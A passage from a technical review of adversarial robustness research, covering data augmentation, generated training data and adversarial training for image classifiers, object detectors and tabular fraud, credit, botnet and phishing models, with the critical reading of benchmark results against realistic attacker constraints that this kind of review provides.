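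Rebuffi and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging weights as a kind of vote. They took three versions of one CutMix model from different moments in training. All three classified about the same number of attacked pictures correctly, but on 10,000 pictures each made on average 888 errors that neither of the others made. A majority vote among such versions can correct many of these errors. Averaging the weights approximates this vote because adversarially trained models behave almost linearly around an input, and for linear models, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the answers.

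Averaging versions of a model works best when all of them are good. With cropping, the later versions have overfitted, so a long average includes many weak ones. The best τ for cropping was 0.9925, which mostly covers the last few hundred steps. With CutMix, a longer average gave better results at every setting the researchers tried.

The type of alteration also mattered. Mixup with averaging beat cropping by only 0.9 points and worked best when the blended picture stayed close to one of the originals. CutMix and Cutout worked best with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, about 39% of the picture. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail that a robust model needs, while pasting a patch preserves it within each region.

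This contrasts with Yoo and Yoon's theory, which favours methods that produce copies near the original. One possible reason is that adversarial training already covers the space close to each picture, so alterations that move further from the original add more.

The gain also depends on the images and the network. CutMix added only 0.5 points on house numbers, because these photographs often contain several digits and a pasted patch can make them confusing. On the smallest network, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6.

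### How much each part contributes

In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model classified only 1.5% of pictures correctly under an attack with the same budget of 8/255. The network with 36 million weights reached 42.3% with adversarial training alone. The gap of about 41 points is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different networks and attacks, but it's much larger than any other gain here.

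Random cropping then adds 11 points, and using CutMix instead, along with averaging, adds another 4. The larger network adds a further 2.6. Together, random alterations and averaging add about 15 points to an adversarially trained model. As the previous section showed, random alterations do very little without adversarial training, so a company with budget for only one should choose adversarial training.

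### Pictures from a generator

The 500,000 extra pictures that Rice and colleagues used came from outside CIFAR-10. Companies often have no such source of extra data, particularly for confirmed fraud. Researchers therefore asked whether a generator trained only on the original pictures could produce the extra ones.

Generated pictures can help even though the generator has seen nothing that the classifier hasn't, because it can produce new pictures that lie between the known ones. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) argued in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary alterations stay too close to the original picture. To test this, they took 10,000 altered pictures and found the most similar original for each across the training and test sets. Ideally, the nearest original would come from either set equally often. Real pictures from outside the dataset came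 close to this, but Mixup, Cutout and CutMix copies mostly lay nearest to training pictures.

A diffusion model was the most useful of the three kinds of generator compared. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture appears. Its pictures raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 63.58%, and combining them with random alterations raised it to 64.20%. The best model trained with real outside pictures had reached 65.87% at the time, so the generated pictures closed most of the gap.

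In a follow-up paper, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) reached 66.10%. They also found that unrealistic random pictures could improve robustness. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from giving the model more data to fit, which makes overfitting harder, and doesn't require the generated images to be realistic.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the approach with a newer diffusion model and improved the result to 70.69%. On the version with 100 classes they reached 42.67%, about 8 points more than before. Their models also beat earlier ones trained with real outside data.

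Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then measured how far this approach could go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, from generators of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this α is unrelated to the step size in PGD. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while E is the part that remains however large they become. Lower-quality pictures change B and raise E, so a company can't make up for a bad generator just by generating more pictures.

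Picture quality also affects how best to divide extra computing between a larger network and more pictures. With the worst generator, the best use of ten times the computing was a network about 5.4 times as large and about 1.9 times as many pictures. With one of the best generators, it was a network about 3.6 times as large and about 2.7 times as many pictures.

Guided by these results, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model on 300 million generated pictures. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous best. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real training pictures, so the model trained on 6,000 generated pictures for every real one.

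Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect data. They then showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. From this small test, they estimate that people would also get only about 90% of attacked pictures right, because the attack changes roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fits. So 100% is the wrong target for this test, but the best model was still about 16 points below people. They estimate that closing that gap by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing.

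More recent work uses the generator in other ways. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's internal representations of pictures are partly robust. Training the classifier to match them, as an additional goal, consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets tested.

Generated data raised the best CIFAR-10 result from about 60% in 2021 to 74% in 2024. That gain took three years of work on a set of tiny pictures with ten classes. A company with a few thousand confirmed frauds gives a generator much less to learn from. The generator can fill gaps between known frauds, but it can't reliably produce a scheme missing from the company's records.

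### One alteration or several

Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and Mixup one at a time. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) combined AutoAugment, which draws on a wide range of alterations, with cropping, flipping and Cutout. They followed the training settings of Rice and colleagues but reached a different conclusion. The model overfitted less as the alterations became more varied, and its peak robust accuracy also improved slightly. This experiment didn't use weight averaging, so variety may explain part of the disagreement.

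Tack and colleagues also added a consistency penalty. The program makes two random versions of a picture, attacks each, and penalises the model if its answers to the attacked versions differ. This raised robust accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% and clean accuracy from 85.4% to 86.5%.

AugMix uses a similar penalty but compares versions of an input that haven't been attacked. When Tack and colleagues added this type of penalty to adversarial training, clean accuracy rose to 88.0% but robust accuracy fell to 53.1%. A technique that helps with accidental changes can therefore weaken a model against attacks, even when it's part of adversarial training.

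*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, also supports using varied alterations. Hyperspectral images record hundreds of narrow bands of light, which lets a classifier tell, for example, bare soil from meadow. The study combined adversarial training with a version of RandAugment containing 11 types of alteration, such as rotation, slanting and changes of contrast. The program applied two randomly chosen alterations to each image, then searched for the worst-case change to the altered image.

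Zhang and colleagues found that no single type of alteration reliably improved robust accuracy, although rotation helped marginally. Robust accuracy rose steadily as they enlarged the pool of alterations from 2 types to 11. Mixup, Cutout, CutMix and AugMix gave unsatisfactory results, which the researchers attribute to these methods breaking up the smooth spatial structure of the images. But CutMix was the best method on CIFAR-10, so a team shouldn't assume that a ranking from one kind of data will hold for another.

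They tested the combination on six networks and four image datasets against a 50-step PGD attack. It beat plain adversarial training by 2.5 to 36.6 points in all 24 comparisons. The largest gains call for some caution. One network scored 97.4% under attack and 98.3% on clean images, which would mean the attack had almost no effect. Another scored 78.7% under the same attack without any adversarial training, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 models score close to zero. These networks are designed to resist attacks, but such scores can also mean that the attack is missing harmful changes that exist.

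Elsewhere in the study, scores varied widely with the choice of attack. On images of Houston, a standard network with plain adversarial training scored 83.9% against one well-known attack, 34.2% against PGD and 27.5% against AutoAttack. The evidence that variety helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular score.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the remaining errors were unevenly spread. On one set of images, the adversarially trained model misclassified attacked pixels from several classes as "meadows", and bare soil accounted for a disproportionate share of these errors. In a fraud model, a similar pattern might mean good average robustness but almost none for one type of fraud, so it makes sense to report results for each type separately.

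### Why protection may not extend to other kinds of change

Adversarial training trains a model only on changes in the set S. Most of the results above are for attacks that can move each colour value only a limited distance. An attacker might instead change a few values a lot, and a model that resists many small changes can be especially vulnerable to this.

Suppose two loan models each use 100 fields, measured in standard deviations, and both give a bad application a score 0.4 above the threshold for declining it. Model A has a weight of 1 on one field and 0 on the others, while Model B has a weight of 0.1 on every field.

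- A broker who shifts every field by 0.05 lowers model A's score by 0.05 and model B's by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Model A still declines the application, but model B approves it.
- A broker who can make changes adding up to 2, spread in any way, lowers model A's score by 2 and model B's by only 0.2. Now model A approves the application and model B declines it.

Training against the first broker favours a model like A, which is the wrong choice against the second. No weighted average of the two models withstands both brokers, because it would need at least 22% of model A to withstand the first and at most 11% to withstand the second.

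*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studied this trade-off in theory and experiments. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the attacker could either move every colour value by up to 4 of 255 steps or make changes totalling up to 2,000 steps, enough to move seven colour values all the way from dark to light.

Tramèr and Boneh's scores may be too favourable. Maini, Wong and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks. A restart runs the search again from another random point and keeps the most harmful result, so it can find changes that a single run misses.

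Random alterations can help a model resist types of attack that weren't used in its training. Tack and colleagues trained models only against attacks that capped the change to each colour value, then tested them against attacks that capped the total change instead. A model trained with TRADES classified 29.6% of the attacked pictures correctly. Adding varied alterations and the consistency penalty raised this to 48.3%, a large improvement, though the model still misclassified more than half the pictures.

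A company can train against several kinds of change at once, though it may lose some protection against each. It first has to decide which changes its attackers can make. Later sections cover this question for business records, including what happens when one attack replaces another in credit scoring.

### Patches that hide objects from a camera

Shops without staff rely on cameras to detect what customers pick up. An attacker could hold or wear an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes the detector overlook an object. The patch is easy to see, so a limit of 8/255 on each colour value does not apply to this attack. The size and position of the patch limit the attacker instead.

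Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, tested adversarial training against such patches on YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. To make a patch, the attacker starts with a square of random noise and adjusts its pixels to lower the detector's confidence that an object is present, while varying the patch's position. The patches covered 25% to 30% of each test picture.

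Making one patch in the usual way took 49 hours. Lee and colleagues made 25 patches in 113 hours by working on small random samples of pictures, although these patches were slightly less effective. They then retrained the detector on pictures, half of them clean and half carrying one of 50 patches. The table shows the share of objects the detector missed.

| Test pictures | Original detector | Retrained detector |
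|---|---|---|
| No patch | about 40% | about 39% |
| Patches of random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| Patches used in the retraining | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches made against the retrained detector | not applicable | 58.8% |

The figures without a patch come from the detector's published recall and may reflect a different confidence threshold from the other figures. They still show that "attack success" in this study includes many objects the detector would have missed anyway. Covering part of the picture with random noise caused more misses, and the deliberate design of the patch added about 10 points beyond that.

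Retraining seems to work very well against the patches used in training, reducing the share of missed objects from 62.1% to 16.2%. But the retrained detector apparently finds objects more easily in patched pictures than in clean ones, which is implausible. The patched test pictures may have overlapped with those used in training.

New patches provide a more informative test. When an attacker makes them against the retrained detector, they still hide 58.8% of objects, only 3.3 percentage points fewer than before. Lee and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but it would make little practical difference to a shop.

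The likely reason is that the retraining lacked the central feature of adversarial training, which is that the PGD loop searches for new adversarial examples every time the weights change. Lee and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 50 patches made in advance, because making new ones at every step would have taken far too long. The detector learned to handle those patches, but the attacker then made a new one.

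## What can a fraudster change in a record, and how does that alter the results?

A fraudster can change some fields of a record freely, others only with effort or expense, and many not at all. The altered record must also obey the institution's rules, or software can reject it before the model scores it. Tests that ignore these limits can make a model look safer or more vulnerable than it is. In one benchmark, a loan model seemed almost immune until the researchers made the attack follow the rules. A payment model in the same benchmark seemed badly exposed until they locked the fields that a card thief can't change.

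### Rules, and who controls each field

Domain constraints are the rules a record must obey to be valid. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, divides them into rules about which fields can change, what form a single field can take, and how fields relate to each other. In a loan application, for example, the applicant can't edit the credit history, the amount has to be positive, and the monthly instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and term.

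The instalment follows a formula:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

L is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. For $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, (1 + r)^t is 1.43077 and the instalment is $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is invalid, and the bank can catch it by redoing the calculation. The correct instalment for $9,000 over the same term and rate is $298.93, so an applicant who chooses the amount cannot also choose the instalment.

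Researchers often leave such relationships out. The review found 28 studies that enforced them, fewer than enforced either of the other two kinds of rule, and only 13 that enforced all three.

A record can be valid and still be impossible for a fraudster to produce. A borrower can misstate income or ask for a different amount, but the credit bureau supplies the payment history and the lender calculates its own risk scores.

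A card thief has less information than a borrower. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the fields of a payment into those the thief chooses, such as the amount, those the thief knows but can't change, such as the card number, and those the thief can't see. The hidden fields include totals that the bank calculates from past payments on the card and at the shop terminal. A $300 payment might look normal on one card and suspicious on another, and the thief doesn't know which kind of card they have. Finding out would usually take malware on the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing or cloning a card.

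The thief also can't practise on the model, because each query is a real payment and a bad guess may get the card blocked. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) adds that the thief may get feedback late, which makes it harder to learn from each attempt.

Lunghi and colleagues argue that a fraudulent payment doesn't need to look natural, because investigators see only the few most suspicious payments. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), however, cites work with a major bank in which staff could stop attacks through manual checks. Both can be right, since a lender may have someone read a loan application, but nobody reads every card payment.

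### The same attack under different rules

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these limits matter by running the same attack on the same models under different rules, using four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | Rules in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | One category per field, no negative amounts or counts |
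| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | Instalment formula, limits between fields, one loan term |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One category per field, permitted ranges |

Zeng and colleagues tested a small neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is common in fraud detection, but *TabularBench*, a broader benchmark, covers only neural networks. The researchers repeated the experiments with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run, and averaged the results.

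The main attack was CAPGD, a version of PGD for tables from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. It ran for ten steps against the neural network and could change each column by up to 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical field. In the earlier bank example, that would be $100 of monthly income or about three months in the current job.

The researchers used four protocols:

- Unconstrained. The attack changes any column, and nobody checks the result.
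- Filtered afterwards. The attack runs in the same way, and the program then discards the invalid records.
- Constrained during the attack. After each step, the program repairs the record. If the attack has lowered the loan amount, the program recalculates the instalment, and the next step starts from the repaired record.
- Constrained with a mask. The program also blocks every change to the fields that the attacker can't control.

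The table shows the average number of successful attacks on the undefended neural network that were also valid records.

| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Constrained during the attack | Constrained with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The unconstrained attack on the Lending Club data rarely produced valid records, because it shifts many columns slightly at once and the instalment then almost never matches the other fields. Filtering out the invalid records afterwards would leave about four valid attacks among roughly 26,800 tested loans, and a bank that tested only this way might wrongly conclude that its model was safe. When the program repaired each record as it went, the attack succeeded on about a tenth of the loans.

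On Lending Club, locking every field except the borrower's own produced more valid attacks. About 2,830 decisions changed with or without this mask, but all of the altered records were valid with it, compared with 73% without it. The repair only corrected the instalment, so an attack without the mask could still break other rules, for instance by giving a borrower more open accounts than accounts in total.

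The attack also reduced PR-AUC on Lending Club from 0.308 to 0.105, with or without the mask. A random ranking would score about 0.20, because a fifth of the loans defaulted, so the attacked model tended to rank defaulters below borrowers who repaid. Zeng and colleagues count any changed decision as a successful attack, which can include good borrowers whom the model refused because of the attack.

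On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect. It reduced the valid attacks from 93.7 to 4.3 and raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.079 to 0.412, close to the clean score of 0.433. Zeng and colleagues explain that the result depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with the fields the model relies on. The Lending Club model relies heavily on fields that borrowers can alter, while the IEEE-CIS model gets most of its information from other fields. The IEEE-CIS dataset has 392 columns. According to a guide to the data in Actuaries Institute's *Py*, 339 of them are rankings, counts and similar features that the payment company Vesta calculated, so a thief cannot directly change most of the record.

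The figure of 4.3 may still be too low. Zeng and colleagues call their mask conservative, and a thief can sometimes influence a locked field indirectly, for example by making several small payments that change the card's later counts.

The budget also prevents the constrained attacks from changing a category, such as the type of merchant, which a real thief could do easily. The model stores a category as a row of zeros with a single one, so "Visa" might be 1 and "Mastercard" 0. A change of 0.1 can only turn these into 0.9 and 0.1, and the repair then picks the largest value, which is always the original category. This probably explains much of why the constrained attack did less damage on Sparkov, where most columns represent categories. PR-AUC there fell from 0.626 to 0.005 under the unconstrained attack, but only to 0.440 once the program repaired the categories.

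Other studies support building the rules into the attack. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) identified 94 limits on single fields, 19 unchangeable fields and 10 relationships in the Lending Club data. Ordinary PGD changed the model's decision on 22.2% of the bad applications, but none of the altered records were valid. After a mathematical solver repaired the records, they no longer fooled the model. In *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024), adding a layer that enforces the rules raised the attack success rate in 38 of 48 comparisons.

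### Choosing a model from filtered results

Filtering can also distort the choice of model. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, almost no altered records passed the filter, and the filtered PR-AUC was identical to the clean score. A team that compares filtered scores may therefore be measuring how well the models handle unaltered records.

Zeng and colleagues compared the three types of model with Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the harmful ones. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network did best under the unconstrained attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.109, and XGBoost did worst, with 0.037. After filtering, XGBoost came first with 0.548 and the neural network last with 0.432. The neural network's filtered score is again almost the same as its clean score, so the filtered ranking is weak evidence of how well each model resists attack.

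Testing a model with a single black-box attack isn't enough either. On the anonymised card payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's decisions. A company that had run only Square Attack would have had no reason to suspect a weakness. The comparison is rough, because the two attacks may not have allowed changes of the same size.

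### Adversarial training, clipping and ensembles

Zeng and colleagues then compared defences. Adversarial training added examples made with CAPGD to the neural network's training data. Input clipping moved any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before the model scored the record. The table shows PR-AUC under attack, with the mask applied to every dataset except the anonymised card payments, which have no rules to enforce.

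| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped most where the attacker had the most power. On Lending Club, it tripled the score. On IEEE-CIS, the gain was only 0.041, barely more than the standard deviation of 0.033 across the undefended runs. Adversarial training didn't help on the anonymised card payments, but that result is weak evidence because each test set was 2% of the full data, with about ten frauds, and the undefended scores had a standard deviation of 0.262.

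Clipping didn't improve the score on any dataset. The attack moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely pushes one past the clipping limit of three standard deviations. But clipping removes information from values that were already extreme, which may be why it lowered the score on Sparkov. A fraud team that clipped a very large payment, for example, would lose useful evidence.

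The ensemble did best on the anonymised card payments and very badly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. It scored 0.030 on IEEE-CIS, lower than its 0.063 under the unconstrained Square Attack, which is strange because this test is supposed to restrict the attacker. Zeng and colleagues present the ensemble as a comparison between models, not as a defence of the neural network. These scores are too inconsistent to justify buying an ensemble or ruling one out.

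The adversarial training results also leave some doubt. On Lending Club, the defended model scored 0.316 under attack, higher than the undefended model's 0.308 on clean records, and the same happened on IEEE-CIS. Adversarial training may have improved the models overall, or CAPGD may have missed changes that would lower their scores. The defended models' scores on clean records would help to tell these explanations apart, but Zeng and colleagues don't report them.

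Simonetto and colleagues developed a stronger search, MoEvA2, which keeps a set of altered records, recombines them, and selects those that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules. Against a neural network, it succeeded on 97.48% of the bad Lending Club applications, and on 85.20% after the researchers retrained the network on valid examples from the same search. This deliberately harsh test allowed the attacker four times the budget used in training. With a random forest, another type of tree model, retraining reduced the success rate from 41.51% to 3.90%. Zeng and colleagues left a comparison with MoEvA2 for future work, so 0.316 is not a reliable guide to the score under a stronger attack.

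### Measuring changes in money

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their budget doesn't represent an attacker's real costs. It lets the attacker change every unlocked numerical field by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, whether the change is free or expensive.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that distance is the wrong way to measure changes to tabular data. Their example is a fraudulent payment of $200 from an Android phone. Switching to an iPhone has a price, but it is unclear whether it counts as a small change. Raising the payment to $2,000 is a larger change than raising it to $201, yet the fraudster may prefer it because it brings in more money. They therefore assume, as the early spam researchers did, that the attacker goes ahead only if the gain is worth the cost of the changes.

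Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), some of whom are employees of Ant Group, worked with a large online payment company on *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*. They report that fraudsters who want an account that looks established can buy one about six months old for around $42, compared with roughly $21 for a new one. The extra $21 is negligible for a fraud worth $2,000 but makes one worth $15 unprofitable. When account prices rose, over 60% of the fraudsters on the company's platform stopped buying new accounts for this purpose.

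Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a cautious lower estimate of what each change costs a fraudster, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. They also found that treating every record as equally important when defending a model can make it weaker against attackers who concentrate on the most valuable records. A bank should therefore train its model against larger changes to records of large loans than to those of small ones.

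### Training on records a fraudster could submit

Examples for adversarial training should be valid records that the attacker could produce. Invalid examples prepare the model for records that simple checks would reject. Examples that change fields the attacker cannot alter can do more harm, because they teach the model to give less weight to its most reliable information.

Suppose a model predicts defaults from two fields, low income and missed payments, and a defaulter has a value of 0.4 in each. The attack may lower a field by 0.3. If it lowers both, both fall to 0.1. With logistic loss, each weight moves in proportion to its field's value, so training on this record raises both weights equally. But a real applicant can only misstate income, so low income falls to 0.1 and missed payments stays at 0.4. Training on that record raises the weight on missed payments four times as much as the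 weight on low income, so the model learns to rely more on the field that the applicant can't falsify.

A company can build realistic adversarial examples by listing who controls each field, blocking changes to the rest, and recalculating dependent fields such as the instalment after every step. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), enforcing the rules added little to the time an attack took. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) suggests choosing a realistic size for the changes by comparing original and altered versions of the same record. A bank may already have such pairs, for instance when a broker resubmits a declined application with a higher income.

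As with images, the search for adversarial training examples also has to be strong. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained their neural network on valid examples from a weaker, gradient-based attack, MoEvA2 still succeeded on 94.90% of applications, compared with 85.20% after retraining on MoEvA2's own examples.

Adversarial training may achieve little if its examples don't match what fraudsters do. In the most realistic test so far, Tan and colleagues trained models on the payment company's transactions from October and November 2022 and tested them on the next two months, which included a wave of attacks in January that doubled the company's loss rate. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. An ordinary neural network scored 0.550. Adversarial training with PGD scored 0.544, and the best of the four versions of adversarial training they tried scored 0.583.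 PGD also lowered ROC AUC from 0.751 to 0.650.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes. They used attacks designed for images, which limit how much each field can change, whereas fraudsters can change an amount or an account's age by as much as they can afford. The attacks may also have changed the wrong fields, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A mismatch between training and attack also weakened the defence in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer loans.

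Tan and colleagues' own method raised F1 to 0.683. It randomly blanks fields, much as Cutout blanks part of a picture, but it more often blanks those that are cheap to falsify. The company's security experts sorted the fields by cost, and the program kept expensive fields 90% of the time and cheap ones 65%, both in training and in use. The system normally uses a second model that sees every field, but switches to the first when their answers differ too much. The researchers were testing their own design, and the result comes from a single company. But the experts needed only rough estimates of relative cost, which most fraud teams could produce for their own records.

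## How much does augmentation protect credit, botnet and phishing-link models?

Adversarial training gives many of these models strong protection but ruins a few. CutMix and synthetic data usually protect much less on their own, and a method that helps one model can harm another. Published scores can overstate the benefit. Some phishing models catch nearly all attacked links only because they also flag most genuine links, and some credit models seem to detect the artificial changes in the test.

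### Making new rows for a table

CutMix works on tables as well as pictures. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark for comparing defences for tabular models, uses a version that builds a new row from two rows of the same class, taking a random half of the fields from one and the rest from the other. For example, it can combine the records of two borrowers who defaulted to create a third defaulter's record. The new row keeps the label the two rows share, whereas CutMix for pictures blends the labels.

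The new row may be impossible, though. If one defaulter borrowed $10,000 with an instalment of $332.14 and the other borrowed $9,000 with an instalment of $298.93, CutMix can combine the first amount with the second instalment, which violates the formula from the previous section.

Generators learn from the whole table instead of combining two rows. The benchmark used five:

- WGAN trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into rows, and the other tries to tell those rows from real ones.
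- TableGAN adds a third network, which learns how a row's label relates to its other fields.
- CTGAN first chooses a category, such as a loan for a wedding, and then generates a row that contains it. It chooses according to the logarithm of each category's count, so that rare categories get more practice. With 10,000 loans for debt consolidation and 100 for weddings, it chooses debt consolidation only twice as often.
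- TVAE compresses each row into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the row from them. Fresh random numbers then give new rows.
- GOGGLE learns which fields depend on each other, such as amount and instalment, and generates each field from those linked to it.

None of these methods searches for the model's weaknesses. Going by the results for pictures, they should help mainly when combined with adversarial training.

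### A benchmark of more than 200 models

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy chose five public datasets whose fields have to obey rules.

| Task | Rows | Fields | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring (Lending Club) | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Botnet detection | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Phishing-link detection | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| Malware detection | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| Survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

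A botnet is a group of hijacked computers, and the detector looks for its traffic on a university network. The phishing model uses facts about the link, such as its length, the number of slashes and the site's rank in search engines, and doesn't read the web page itself.

The researchers trained five types of neural network. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weights some fields more than others for each row. STG learns which fields to ignore, RLN adjusts how strongly it restrains each of its weights, and VIME is first trained to fill in hidden values. The researchers trained each network with one of the augmentations or none, and with or without adversarial training. They added an equal number of new rows to every batch of real ones, and in adversarial training they attacked half of the real rows and half of the new ones.

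The test attack combined CAPGD with the MoEvA search, both described in the previous section. An attempt counted as a success only if the altered row obeyed the rules.

Robust accuracy in this benchmark covers only the rows that an attacker would want to disguise, such as bad loans, botnet connections and phishing links. It is the share of these that the model still catches after the attack. False alarms don't affect it, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

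The benchmark's leaderboard had an example of this problem in June 2024. Among the STG botnet detectors, the one with adversarial training and TVAE rows ranked first with 98.3%, while the ordinary STG model scored 95.3%. But only 1.3% of the top model's alarms were genuine. On a test set of about 55,000 connections, it would raise roughly 31,000 false alarms to catch 400 botnet connections, while the ordinary model would raise about seven to catch 388.

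### Adversarial training on its own

The table shows robust accuracy with ordinary training and then with adversarial training, without any new rows.

| Network | Credit | Botnet | Phishing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% → 70.3% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 8.9% → 56.7% |
| RLN | 0.0% → 63.0% | 94.1% → 97.1% | 10.8% → 56.2% |
| VIME | 2.4% → 10.4% | 40.8% → 94.0% | 49.5% → 69.8% |
| STG | 53.6% → 12.1% | 95.3% → 95.1% | 58.0% → 90.0% |
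| TabNet | 0.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 11.0% → 91.8% |

TabTransformer did gain on credit data, but it also turned down more borrowers who would have repaid. The published accuracy and recall imply that the ordinary model refused about 38% of the borrowers who went on to repay, and the adversarially trained one refused about 45%. On botnet traffic, VIME gained 53 points with no increase in false alarms, the clearest success in the table.

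STG's fall on credit data came from the model refusing far fewer borrowers after adversarial training, not from it becoming easier to attack. It caught 66.4% of unaltered bad loans after ordinary training but only 15.6% after adversarial training, while the share of good borrowers it refused fell from about 36% to 6%. In both cases, the attack made it miss about a fifth of the bad loans it had caught. Its ROC AUC on clean data fell only from 0.709 to 0.679, so it still ranked borrowers almost as well, and a bank could probably recover most of the lost detections by lowering the threshold for refusal. The bank would then have to test the model under attack again.

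TabNet failed in a similar way after adversarial training, approving every loan and missing nearly every botnet connection. A team that trains this way should check recall and false alarms on clean data before looking at any robustness score.

Malware models with ordinary training scored between 93% and 97% under attack. Simonetto and colleagues describe them as completely robust, but also say the dataset is challenging to attack because it has so many fields. The high scores may therefore be partly due to the limits of the attack.

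### CutMix and synthetic data on their own

On credit data, augmentation alone made almost no difference to robust accuracy. TabTransformer scored 7.9% without it and between 4.8% and 10.1% with it, and RLN never got above 0.5%. CTGAN seemed to help STG, which rose from 53.6% to 59.5%, but the share of good borrowers STG refused also rose, from 36% to about 58%.

The results for phishing links varied more. The table's last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which is possible because half the links in the data are genuine.

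| Network and training | Unaltered phishing links caught | Attacked phishing links caught | Genuine links flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, ordinary | 93.6% | 8.9% | 6% |
| TabTransformer, CTGAN only | 94.2% | 25.3% | 7% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial | 93.9% | 56.7% | 8% |
| STG, adversarial | 94.3% | 90.0% | 22% |
| TabNet, ordinary | 93.4% | 11.0% | 5% |
| TabNet, TableGAN only | 89.6% | 87.8% | 18% |
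| TabNet, WGAN only | 99.8% | 95.2% | 77% |
| TabNet, adversarial | 99.5% | 91.8% | 59% |

CTGAN gave TabTransformer a useful improvement with little downside, but adversarial training helped far more. CutMix reduced TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 8.9% to 1.8%.

Simonetto and colleagues report that augmentation alone can beat adversarial training alone on phishing links, and name GOGGLE and CTGAN as examples. Their detailed results support this only for TabNet with CTGAN or WGAN. Those two TabNet models flagged about 60% and 77% of genuine links as phishing, which would make them useless as email filters. The adversarially trained TabNet was hardly better.

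TabNet with TableGAN caught 87.8% of attacked links but also flagged 18% of genuine ones. Part of its gain over ordinary TabNet may come from a stricter threshold. A fair comparison would make ordinary TabNet stricter until it also flagged 18% of genuine links, and then attack it again.

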